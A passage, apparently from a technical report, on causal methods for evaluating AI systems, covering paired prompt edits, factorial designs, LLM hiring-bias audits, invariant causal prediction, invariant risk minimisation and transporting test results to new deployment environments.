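| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the effects measured for BERT and for people well aligned, but the effects of service and ambience were over a third larger for BERT. An invariance test could not have revealed this difference, because the correct effect was not zero.

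Causal software testing also specifies how large an effect should be. In the Causal Testing Framework, a software tool, a test consists of a starting configuration, an intervention and an expected range for the resulting change. In one example, a simulated classroom epidemic, the tester expects masks to reduce infections by between 10% and 20%. The tester can run the simulation with and without masks, or estimate the effect from existing runs. Using existing runs saves computing time but requires a causal graph that shows which variables to adjust for, such as room size if it affected both the choice of precaution and the spread of the virus. It also requires past runs of each relevant kind both with and without masks (the overlap condition). An evaluator using a chatbot's logs this way would need the same assumptions, but sending new pairs of prompts avoids most of them.

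### When an edit changes too much

As with the politeness prefixes, an edit in a paired test can change more than the intended concept. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a *compound treatment*. To test the effect of gender, an evaluator can replace "he" with "she", state the patient's gender or change a first name. The model may respond differently to each edit, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until the evaluator specifies the wording.

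Some edits change two things at once. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how gendered language in job advertisements affects recruitment, but its gender experiments changed the job title together with the description, so a difference in the model's ratings could come from either. Changing a name is a less obvious case because a name can suggest age or social class as well as race, and a rare name may affect a model because it is unfamiliar.

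Human reviewers can catch many faulty edits. For the restaurant reviews, five people labelled how each text described the food, service, ambience and noise, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit achieved its goal. The labels also let the researchers select pairs that differed in only one aspect. However, the labels did not cover length or writing style, and the editors often had to rewrite much of a review.

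Yang and colleagues used control edits to test their procedure. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male, a question the swap should strongly affect. The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, so the procedure could detect a strong effect. The researchers also raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, which this edit should barely affect. On the smaller model, four of their five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline. When they applied the procedure to an earlier study's edits of gender and style, only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a larger effect than rewording did, and all five involved expressive language such as exclamations. With only 100 cases, the test could have missed smaller effects.

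An evaluator can also express the same concept in several independent ways. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model suggested concepts that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and wrote paired edits for each. A model acting as judge then discarded concepts whose edits introduced other changes. In the hiring task, the edits signalled gender through pronouns, first names ("Neil" became "Neila") or phrases such as "male Director". The paper lists four versions of the gender concept for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured women in all of them, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. This agreement makes it less likely that one odd wording caused the result, although the paper lists only statistically significant effects that the model did not mention in its reasoning. Some of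 the automatic edits were also implausible, such as one that gave a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation.

### Effects that depend on context

Even a clean edit can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose that replacing a word raises a model's failure rate by 10 percentage points in short prompts and lowers it by 10 in long ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives

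$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$$

If 90% of the prompts in deployment are long, the effect there is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8 \text{ percentage points}$$

An evaluator who reports the effect separately for each length can recalculate it for another mix of lengths, as with the failure rates for type A and type B cases. At least 10% of the outcomes must change at each length, so if the average is near zero but the share of pairs with changed outcomes is well above the noise floor, this suggests that opposite effects are cancelling. An average of zero is therefore a weaker result than *counterfactual invariance*, which requires the output to stay the same in every pair.

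Changing one factor at a time can miss such a pattern. An evaluator might replace the word only in short prompts, then vary the length only with the original word, and never see the word's effect in long prompts. A *factorial design* includes every combination of the factors, which allows the evaluator to estimate the *interaction*, the amount by which one factor alters the effect of another:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{effect in long prompts}) - (\text{effect in short prompts}) = -10 - 10 = -20$$

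The evaluator must still report the interaction, because the word's average effect over all combinations is zero in this design too. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as many cases, if the groups are equal in size and have similar variation.

The number of combinations doubles with each added two-valued factor. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combined two kinds of system instruction, one favouring truth and one favouring appeasement, with four manipulative features of a user's message, such as insults or conditional approval. This gave $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ versions of every task. Ten such factors would give 1,024. *TCARD* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer runs, 21 in its example, to look for the few prompt components that matter. Components can strengthen, weaken or cancel each other, and the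 design tests too few combinations to reveal every such interaction. Measuring complicated interactions may be of limited use for prediction, however. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that effects involving many parts of the input were the least stable under slight changes to the prompt's template.

### Hiring decisions with and without company details

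Hiring is now the most common setting for these tests, and the results have legal importance. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action discrimination claims. A 2025 experiment shows that a plain test of such a system could be misleading.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 120 real information technology résumés, minus nine that were very long. They changed names and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four. In the plain setting, the prompt contained little besides the résumé and this instruction. In the realistic setting, it also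 named a company and job locations and included text about the company's culture from its careers page.

In the plain test, four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. With details about Meta in the prompt, all four favoured Black candidates, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from almost zero to between 6 and 9 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less. An employer who relied on the plain test would have concluded that the instruction against bias worked.

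Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering, the gap disappeared, even when the prompt included the details about Meta. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this condition they replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The effect of asking for reasoning thus depended on how selective the job was, so the two factors had to be tested together.

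The realistic setting changed several things at once, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but the gap was about as large after they removed it. Another possible explanation is a lower acceptance rate. In the plain setting, the open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few candidates close enough to rejection for a name to matter and little room for a gap to appear. In the realistic setting, Mistral Small 24B accepted only 40%. Testing a plain prompt with a stricter standard would help show whether the company text or the lower acceptance rate was responsible.

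These models are now old, and later tests show that bias varies between models. Of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White names. Nine newer models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap, including GPT-5.4-mini. The prompts gave the firm's name, the job title and the location, but did not describe the firm's culture. Given Karvonen and Marks's results, the null finding for GPT-5.4-mini is weak evidence about how it would behave with a real employer's full instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues used résumés from Karvonen and Marks together with job descriptions, and the significant racial effects they list also favour Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 points.

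Some results hold when the test format changes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined how *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects age bias. Post-training shifted the bias in the same direction whether the models compared two applicants or rated one. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found much less stability in its tests of 18 models. Its résumés had no names but included cultural details from which a model could infer a candidate's background. Several models treated candidates almost equally when comparing two directly, but less equally when scoring them for a shortlist. Asking for a rationale increased bias on average, whereas it reduced bias in Karvonen and Marks's first comparison. However, the effect varied between models and the trend was not statistically significant.

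A hiring system may also use a model in several stages, for example to summarise a résumé before a recruiter or another model reads it. According to *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a candidate's name can change how favourably the summary presents the same facts, and these differences make later decisions less stable. The effects are rare enough for a small audit to miss them. An employer would need to swap the name in the original résumé and follow each pair through to the final decision, because testing only the last stage would give both candidates the same summary.

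## What invariance across environments shows

The effect of a candidate's name on a model's hiring decisions changed when researchers added company details to the prompt or asked the model to reason first. If the effect had stayed the same in all of those settings, an employer would have had more reason to expect it in their own. The strength of that reason depends on how the settings differed and on exactly what stayed the same. Much of the theory of invariance comes from statisticians who wanted to find causes in data from several environments, and evaluators can apply it to a finished AI system.

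### Why causes give stable predictions

Intervening on one variable in a structural causal model does not change the equations for the other variables, so each of them still depends on its causes in the same way. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) note in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that economists discussed this property as early as 1944, under the name *autonomy*.

A correlation can depend on several equations at once, so a change to any of them can alter it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a chain of three variables as an example. $X_1$ influences the outcome $Y$, which influences $X_2$, and each variable has its own random noise $N$:

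$$X_1 = N_1, \quad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \quad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

Suppose each noise term has a variance of 1 and we want to predict $Y$. The best linear prediction from $X_1$ is $1 \cdot X_1$, and it stays the best whatever happens to $X_1$ or $X_2$. The best linear prediction from $X_2$ alone is $0.67 \cdot X_2$, because $Y$ accounts for two thirds of the variance of $X_2$. If the variance of $X_1$ rises to 4, that share rises to five sixths and the coefficient becomes 0.83, although $Y$ still produces $X_2$ in the same way. If somebody sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction from $X_2$ becomes absurd.

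In the original environment, however, $X_2$ is the better predictor, with a mean squared error of 0.67 against 1 for $X_1$. Anyone who chose the more accurate predictor there would choose the one that fails later. Data from that environment alone cannot show this, because they come from a single distribution and, as *Against All Likelihood* (2026) emphasises, invariance is a property across distributions.

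### Finding causes by looking for stability

Peters and colleagues used this property in reverse. If the direct causes of an outcome predict it in the same way everywhere, we can look for the causes by looking for stable predictions. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Collect data on the features and the outcome in at least two environments, and record which case came from which environment.
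2. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, this means that the regression coefficients and the distribution of the remaining errors are the same.
3. Discard every set that fails the test.
4. Keep only the features that appear in all of the remaining sets.

The table applies this to the chain, with a second environment that raises the variance of $X_1$ from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else.

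| Features in the set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$ is 2 | Variance of $Y$ is 5 | No |
| $X_1$ | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | Coefficient 0.67, error variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.83, error variance 0.83 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

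Two sets of features pass, and the only feature in both is $X_1$, the true cause. The set containing $X_1$ and $X_2$ passes because neither environment changed how $Y$ produces $X_2$, so its predictions would fail if that changed later. A third environment in which the noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 4 would eliminate this set, because the best coefficients would change to 0.8 for $X_1$ and 0.2 for $X_2$. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs similar cases, in which two environments leave two candidate sets and adding a third leaves one.

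If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the method includes a false cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the result cannot contain anything outside the set of true causes if that set passes, so a false cause can appear only when the test wrongly rejects that set. In simulations of 100 scenarios, the method stayed within this limit, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. However, the method is conservative. It was best at finding the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM, a method that relies on noise without a bell-shaped distribution, was best in 54. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method identifies no causes.

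The main assumption is that the outcome's equation and noise distribution stay the same across environments. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. The analyst does not need to know which variables changed between environments, but must not sort cases into environments by the outcome or by anything the outcome influences. For example, if the outcome is whether a chatbot's answer is correct, the analyst should not put conversations in which users complained into a separate environment.

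*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a realistic case in which the main assumption fails. Hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria can give the same patient different labels, so the mechanism that produces the label differs between hospitals, which is called concept shift. Often no set of features then passes the test, and the method names no causes, which is harmless. A wrong set can also pass, but Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the method will still name only direct or indirect causes of the outcome. They also propose a version that tolerates a changed outcome mechanism in a few of the environments.

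### Testing a finished predictor

An evaluator of a black-box system already has a predictor and wants to know whether its success depends on something that may change. The predictor's inputs are often pixels or words, which do not form a short list of variables to test, and even 20 features would have more than a million subsets. The evaluator can instead compare the system's error rate, calibration and response to edits across environments. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right at every level, so it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

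Developers have used the first two comparisons in training. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) summarises one method that penalises differences in error between environments and another that penalises differences between confidence and correctness. A tester can calculate both quantities from a system's outputs if the system reports its confidence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the spread of a predictor's error across environments is informative regardless of how the developer trained it.

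Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a classifier of cows and camels that learned from photographs in which most cows stood on green pasture and most camels in deserts. Suppose that it calls every animal on a green background a cow and every animal on a beige background a camel. The background is a *shortcut feature*, one that goes with the right answer in the test data but does not determine it. The classifier's accuracy is simply the share of images in which the background agrees with the animal:

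| Agreement between background and animal | Accuracy in environment A | Accuracy in environment B | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in A, 80% in B, 10% in deployment | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 90% in A, 90% in B, 10% in deployment | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, the drop from 90% to 80% exposes the problem. With 200 images from each environment, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If agreement were 90% and 88%, the evaluator would need about 3,800 images from each for equally clear evidence. In the second row, no number of images would expose the problem, because agreement is the same in both environments. If the classifier always reported 90% confidence, it would even be calibrated in both, but it would still be wrong nine times out of ten when most of the cows are on beaches.

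An evaluator could expose the shortcut in a single environment by replacing the background and keeping the animal, which would change the classifier's answer every time. This edit breaks the link between background and animal, as moving the pill did in the maze. But the evaluator has to suspect the background first. Comparing environments can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought of, as long as the cue it relies on differs between them.

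A stable error rate is different from a stable response to a feature. The classifier responds to the background in the same way in every environment, and only the share of cases in which this response is correct changes. Its error rate can therefore be stable even though it relies on the wrong feature, as in the second row.

The error rate can also change even when the system relies on the right feature. In Arjovsky and colleagues' own version of the chain, the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, so a predictor that uses only $X_1$ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. An evaluator who required equal errors would reject the only linear predictor whose error stays bounded whatever happens to $X_2$. Invariant causal prediction would reject it too, because the noise in the outcome has changed. When error rates differ, the evaluator still has to find out whether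 the system used a shortcut or the cases in one environment were harder. Edits can help distinguish these explanations.

Average accuracy can be misleading. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a test problem called Colored MNIST, in which a system sees a handwritten digit in red or green and must decide whether it is low or high. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a system that reads the shape perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a system that uses only colour averages 85% and appears to be better. In a third environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and the colour-based system's accuracy falls to 10% while the shape-based system's stays at 75%. The only sign of this problem in the colour-based system's training scores was the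 difference between 80% and 90%.

### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give counterfactual invariance a formal definition. They write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if some property $Z$, such as its sentiment, had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for all values $z$ and $z'$,

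$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

in every case, apart from a set of cases with probability zero. Each review in an ordinary dataset exists in only one version, so nobody can check this directly without making edits. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant predictor's outputs must look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

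In a film review, the writer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the label (the star rating) causes the text. Suppose that a classifier should ignore genre, and that 60% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive but only 40% of reviews of horror films. A classifier that ignores genre and gets 90% of positive and 90% of negative reviews right will call this share of the romantic comedy reviews positive:

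$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

For horror films, the share is 42%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the reviewers' opinions. The classifier calls 90% of truly positive reviews positive in both genres. An evaluator should therefore compare genres separately for each true rating. The predictor's output must be independent of $Z$ given the true label $Y$, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

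By contrast, the text of a product review affects votes on whether it is helpful, because readers vote after reading it. Suppose that predicted helpfulness should not depend on sentiment. Suppose also that book reviews are more often positive and that book buyers vote more often, so product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that sentiment does not affect, and in Veitch and colleagues' model these parts are independent of sentiment. Its predictions should therefore have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$.

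Comparing reviews with equal numbers of votes would be a mistake here. A book review can collect many votes without being especially well written, so among reviews with many votes, the positive ones tend to be of lower quality, and even an invariant predictor would rate them lower. If the link between sentiment and votes comes instead from how the reviews were selected for the dataset, comparing within each label can again be right, provided the link is purely spurious.

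Fairness researchers call the overall comparison *demographic parity* and the comparison within each label *equalised odds*. When $Z$ is a protected characteristic such as sex, an auditor needs to know how the labels arose before using either comparison as evidence of counterfactual invariance.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on clothing reviews after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. A training penalty based on the correct comparison reduced the share of predictions that changed with the signal to 1.4%, while the best result with a penalty based on the wrong comparison was 2.8%. In a task with real reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the link between sentiment and label reversed, and dropped below chance in the helpfulness task.

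Matching the expected pattern does not prove invariance, for the same reason that an average effect of zero does not. Testing pairs gives better evidence if an evaluator can write convincing edits. The group comparison is more useful for logs. Veitch and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor in one environment is the most accurate invariant predictor in another. The causal structure and the frequency of each label must stay the same, and only the non-causal link may change. The predictor's accuracy may still differ between the two environments.

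### Attempts to train for invariance

From 2019, researchers tried to make training itself find stable relations in images and text. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM. It learns a representation $\Phi$, meaning a set of features computed from the input, and a classifier $w$ that uses those features. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the aim is

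$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

The condition requires the same classifier to be the best one for those features in every training environment. Features that include the background would violate it, because the best weight on the background changes between an environment where it matches the animal 80% of the time and one where it matches 90% of the time. The practical version replaces this condition with a penalty.

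*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that invariant risk minimization (IRM) fails when there are too few environments. In the paper's linear model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and others have a relation that varies. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, its best solution uses the varying features.

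Several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two shortcuts each point towards the right answer, with noise of variance 1. Their strengths are 1.5 and 0.5 in one test environment and 0.5 and 1.5 in another. Their sum has a strength of 2 in both, so a system that decides by the sum is right about 92% of the time in each. If both shortcuts reverse in deployment, it is right about 8% of the time. Comparing error rates between the test environments would not reveal this weakness, even though the strength of each shortcut varied between them.

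Without the restriction to linear models, the number of training environments is no longer a useful guide. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the training environments and relies on them elsewhere. With many unstable features, it agrees with the ideal predictor on almost all of the training data, yet nearly every answer can be wrong in an environment where the correlations reverse. They conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training should do just as well. The proof shows that such a predictor can exist but gives little indication of how often training produces one. Still, good results in many similar environments don't guarantee how a system will behave in very different ones.

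*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended relation even in very simple problems and is extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then tested the whole approach. For *DomainBed*, the researchers implemented nine training methods, including IRM, and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. They trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, such as sketches. Ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods. The published version of 2021 reported that no method beat it by more than one percentage point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most earlier gains to inconsistent test procedures. Some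 earlier papers did not explain how the researchers chose their settings, so they may have used the test environment to choose them.

DomainBed mostly tested changes in the appearance of images, such as from photographs to cartoons. Only Colored MNIST had a built-in shortcut that reversed between environments. Galstyan (2022) notes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most of the specialised methods beat ordinary training on toy problems of that kind. DomainBed's comparison is therefore strong evidence that these methods added little on realistic image data, but weaker evidence about cases where a known shortcut reverses.

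Later results are similar. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared training methods on the same fixed image features, so only the training objective differed. IRM and ordinary training both averaged 62.2% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and were within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper's own method did better by about two to four points. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) examined a different kind of stability, in how a model arranges its internal features. It concludes that arranging features the same way across environments does not ensure that they predict the outcome in the same way.

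### How many environments, and of what kind

The number of environments needed depends on what changes between them. In the linear model with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues proved that it is enough to have a baseline and, for each feature, one environment in which only that feature changes. Under stricter conditions, a single well-chosen change can be enough. Changing a variable unrelated to everything else adds no information, however often the evaluator does it.

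Rosenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that to rule out reliance on five known shortcuts that can combine, an evaluator would need to compare at least six environments in which the strengths of the shortcuts vary independently. This holds only if the system combines the shortcuts linearly, and nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts that a language model might use. A sound conclusion about a language model therefore has to stay within the range of conditions that the test environments cover.

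Evaluators can often learn more by building environments than by collecting them. They would learn little about the cow classifier from ten natural datasets in which the background matches the animal about 90% of the time, but its accuracy would fall to 50% on one constructed dataset in which the background matches half the time. Evaluators should also check that the same standard of correctness applied in every environment, for example by having one group of experts relabel a sample from each hospital.

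Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling data from different sources destroys the information about what is stable. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that clinical datasets often lack reliable records of where each case came from. An evaluator who runs new tests can preserve this information by recording the language, prompt template, tools and model version for every case. They should then report the results for each environment separately. On PACS, ordinary training averaged 62.2%, but its results ranged from 93.2% when photographs were the hidden environment to 37.6% when sketches were.

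Estimating how often a system will fail in new environments requires a different design, in which the evaluator draws environments at random from the population of interest, such as all the hospitals that might buy the system. If the system would fail in a share $p$ of them, the probability that it passes in all $n$ sampled environments is $(1-p)^n$. If it passes in all ten sampled hospitals, $p$ could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The system would have to pass in 59 hospitals without a failure to bring that limit below 5%. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would make each hospital's result more precise but would not lower the 26% limit.

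## Carrying test results to an untested environment

An evaluator can estimate how often a system would fail in hospitals generally by testing it in a random sample of them. But a buyer usually cares about one particular hospital, where the system is untested but the patients and routines are partly known. The problem of drawing conclusions about such an environment from results elsewhere is called *transport*. These conclusions always depend on assumptions about how the environments differ, and different assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data.

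### Marking what differs

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) provides a way to state these assumptions. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, then adds a node $S$ with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two environments. The result is called a *selection diagram*. The missing arrows from $S$ matter most, because each one represents an assumption that a mechanism is the same in both environments. If $S$ points to every variable, the test results have no bearing on the new environment.

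A quantity is *transportable* if the diagram, the experimental results from the tested environment and the observations from the new one together determine its value. If two models fit all of this information but give different values, no calculation from it can show which value is correct. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a quantity is transportable, given any selection diagram. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, the procedure is complete, so if it finds no formula for the quantity, none exists under the stated assumptions.

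Their simplest transportable case is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. $S$ points only to age, so the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities. With $z$ for age and an asterisk for the new environment, the effect in New York follows from

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The same formula works for an AI system. Suppose an instruction to hurry raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points on experts' questions and by 12 on beginners' questions. In a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, the average effect is 7 points. If beginners ask 75% of the questions in deployment, the average effect there is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 12 = 9.5$ points.

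Now suppose the evaluator did not record expertise, only whether each prompt contained a spelling mistake. (Pearl and Bareinboim's version replaces age with language skills.) Spelling does not affect the system, but 60% of beginners' prompts contain a mistake and only 20% of experts' prompts do. Overall, 40% of prompts in the test contain a mistake, compared with 50% in deployment. The rise could mean that beginners now ask 75% of the questions, in which case the effect is 9.5 points, or that the same mix of people now types on phones, in which case the effect is still 7 points. Both explanations fit everything the evaluator has measured, so the effect is not transportable. Applying the formula with spelling as $z$ gives 7.4 points, which is wrong under both. Collecting more of the same data would not help, but asking a sample of users about their expertise would.

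The formula also changes if $z$ comes after the intervention. For example, an agent told to hurry may check fewer sources, which may affect whether it fails. The evaluator must then weight by how often the agent checks each number of sources in the new environment *after* the instruction, $P^*(z \mid do(x))$. This weighting also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the number of sources and the outcome.

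The observed link between input and outcome can differ between two environments even when the same mechanism produces the outcome in both. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a numerical example of this, in which the probability of $Y=1$ given $x=1$ is about 0.06 in one environment and 0.34 in the other. A hidden factor that influences both $x$ and $Y$ can cause such a gap, because the same value of $x$ then comes with different hidden conditions in each environment.

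### Reweighting and overlap

When the only difference is how often each kind of case occurs, and the evaluator has recorded the kinds, transport reduces to reweighting. Let $P$ be the test distribution, $Q$ the deployment distribution and $\ell$ the loss, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E_Q[\ell] = E_P[w\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

In the earlier example, type A cases fail 1% of the time and type B cases fail 20% of the time. The mix of A to B is 95/5 in the 1,000 tests and 60/40 in deployment, so each type A case gets a weight of $0.60/0.95 \approx 0.63$ and each type B case a weight of $0.40/0.05 = 8$. The weighted failure rate is 8.6%, the same as calculated earlier.

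Large weights make this estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few cases. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{950 \times 0.63^2 + 50 \times 8^2} \approx 279$$

The 1,000 tests are about as informative as 152 cases drawn from deployment. The formula gives about 279 because it assumes that outcomes vary equally for both types, but they vary much more for type B, which also has the large weights. With 500 tests of each type, the weights would be 1.2 and 0.8 and the effective sample size would be about 960.

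*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows how quickly reweighted estimates can become unreliable as the shift grows. If the mean of a normally distributed input feature shifts by one standard deviation, 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 370. If it shifts by two, that falls to about 18.

Reweighting fails without overlap. Suppose that 10% of the cases in deployment are of a third type, C, which never appeared in the tests. Its weight would be 0.10 divided by zero. Two systems that behave identically on types A and B would produce the same test results even if one never fails on type C and the other always does. If the other 90% of cases fail at 8.6%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 7.7% to 17.7%. A million more tests of types A and B would not narrow that range, but thirty tests of type C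 would. If none of the thirty failed, the failure rate on type C would be below about 10% with 95% confidence, which adds at most one percentage point to the overall rate.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives a medical example. Some events occur only in intensive care, so data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform there.

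For language models, the overlap between testing and deployment depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the prompts. Almost no long prompt in deployment exactly matches one that was tested. Broad kinds of prompt, such as "medical questions", do overlap, but the evaluator then has to assume that the failure rate within each kind is the same in deployment as in testing. That assumption is more believable for narrower kinds, but more of those kinds will be untested.

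### Bounds when there is no single answer

If a quantity is not transportable, an evaluator may still be able to limit its range. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the highest error rate that a given classifier $h$ could have in the new environment:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}^*} \; E_{P^*}\big[\ell(Y, h(X))\big]$$

The maximum is taken over every structural causal model $\mathcal{M}^*$ of the new environment that is consistent with the selection diagram and the data from the tested environments. The calculation treats the classifier as fixed and needs only its outputs, so it suits black-box testing.

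A small case shows how the search can cover every model. If the input $x$ and the outcome $y$ are both yes-or-no variables, only four rules can link them: $y$ is always 0, always 1, the same as $x$, or the opposite of $x$. However complex the hidden influences are, eight probabilities can therefore describe them, one for each combination of a rule and a value of $x$. A program looks for the probabilities that give the highest error in the new environment. They must reproduce the test data, and any mechanism that two environments share must have the same probabilities in both. For images and other complicated inputs, neural networks replace these lists of probabilities.

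Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the problem with three classifiers. The first uses the causes of the outcome and an extra feature that, in the tested environments, almost perfectly records a hidden influence on the outcome. The second uses only the causes, and the third uses only an effect of the outcome.

| Classifier uses | Error in test environment 1 | Error in test environment 2 | Error in one possible new environment |
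|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and the extra feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The last classifier does well without using any causes, because the mechanism that produces its feature does not change. A tester can identify such a feature with a selection diagram, but would reject it by trusting only causes.

For the first classifier, the program found a compatible environment with an error rate of 90%. The true maximum is close to 100% because the assumptions allow the extra feature to record the opposite of the hidden influence almost every time. A numerical search can miss the worst case, so its result is not a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate.

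On Colored MNIST, the digit task in which colour is a shortcut, the program calculated a worst-case error of about 95% for an ordinarily trained classifier. The figure was 65% for one trained with invariant risk minimisation, which is still worse than guessing, and 25% for one that saw only grey images, which is the share of labels the designers had flipped. These figures assume that only the mechanism for colour can change, and nobody has a comparable diagram for everything users might type to a chatbot.

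### The worst shift of a chosen size

Other methods limit the size of the shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues look for the part of the test data, of a chosen size, on which the system does worst. The analyst sorts the variables into a group $W$ whose distribution may change and a group $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed. For a subsample that contains a proportion $p$ of the data, the method computes

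$$R_p = \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{p}\, E_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\ell\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_P\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = p$$

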